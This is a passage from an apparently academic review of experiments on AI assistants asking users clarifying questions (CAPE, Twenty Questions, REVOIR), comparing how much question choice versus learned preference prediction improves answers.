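In Bose and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the benefit came from predicting the user's preferences. When CAPE picked its five questions at random, its answers scored only 0.01 lower on a five-point scale. Random questions closed 21 per cent of the gap between the average-user guess and the full profile, compared with 24 per cent for carefully chosen ones. Without the learned links between preferences, asking more questions improved the answers only slowly. The Battleship result also supports this, as does AssistanceZero, which helped just as much with its search turned off after training.

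The result was different in Twenty Questions, where scoring the questions raised GPT-4o's win rate by a further 22 to 36 percentage points after conflicting guesses had been discarded. This is probably because most questions in that game are nearly useless, so choosing well matters. CAPE's five questions, by contrast, covered a third of a short list, and each reply also helped it predict the other preferences. Clarifying a booking is closer to Twenty Questions, because few of the questions an assistant could ask a traveller would settle which flight to book.

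Neither experiment tested the decision whether to ask at all, because CAPE always had five questions and the game allowed twenty. REVOIR does decide whether to ask, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared it with a version that has the same kind of belief but chooses questions to increase certainty about the user rather than to improve the answer. At the largest word budget, with final answers, that version asked 9.1 questions per case and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. Both versions could predict the user's intent and searched for the best question, so the reduction of 3.5 questions per case came from estimating how much a reply would improve the answer.
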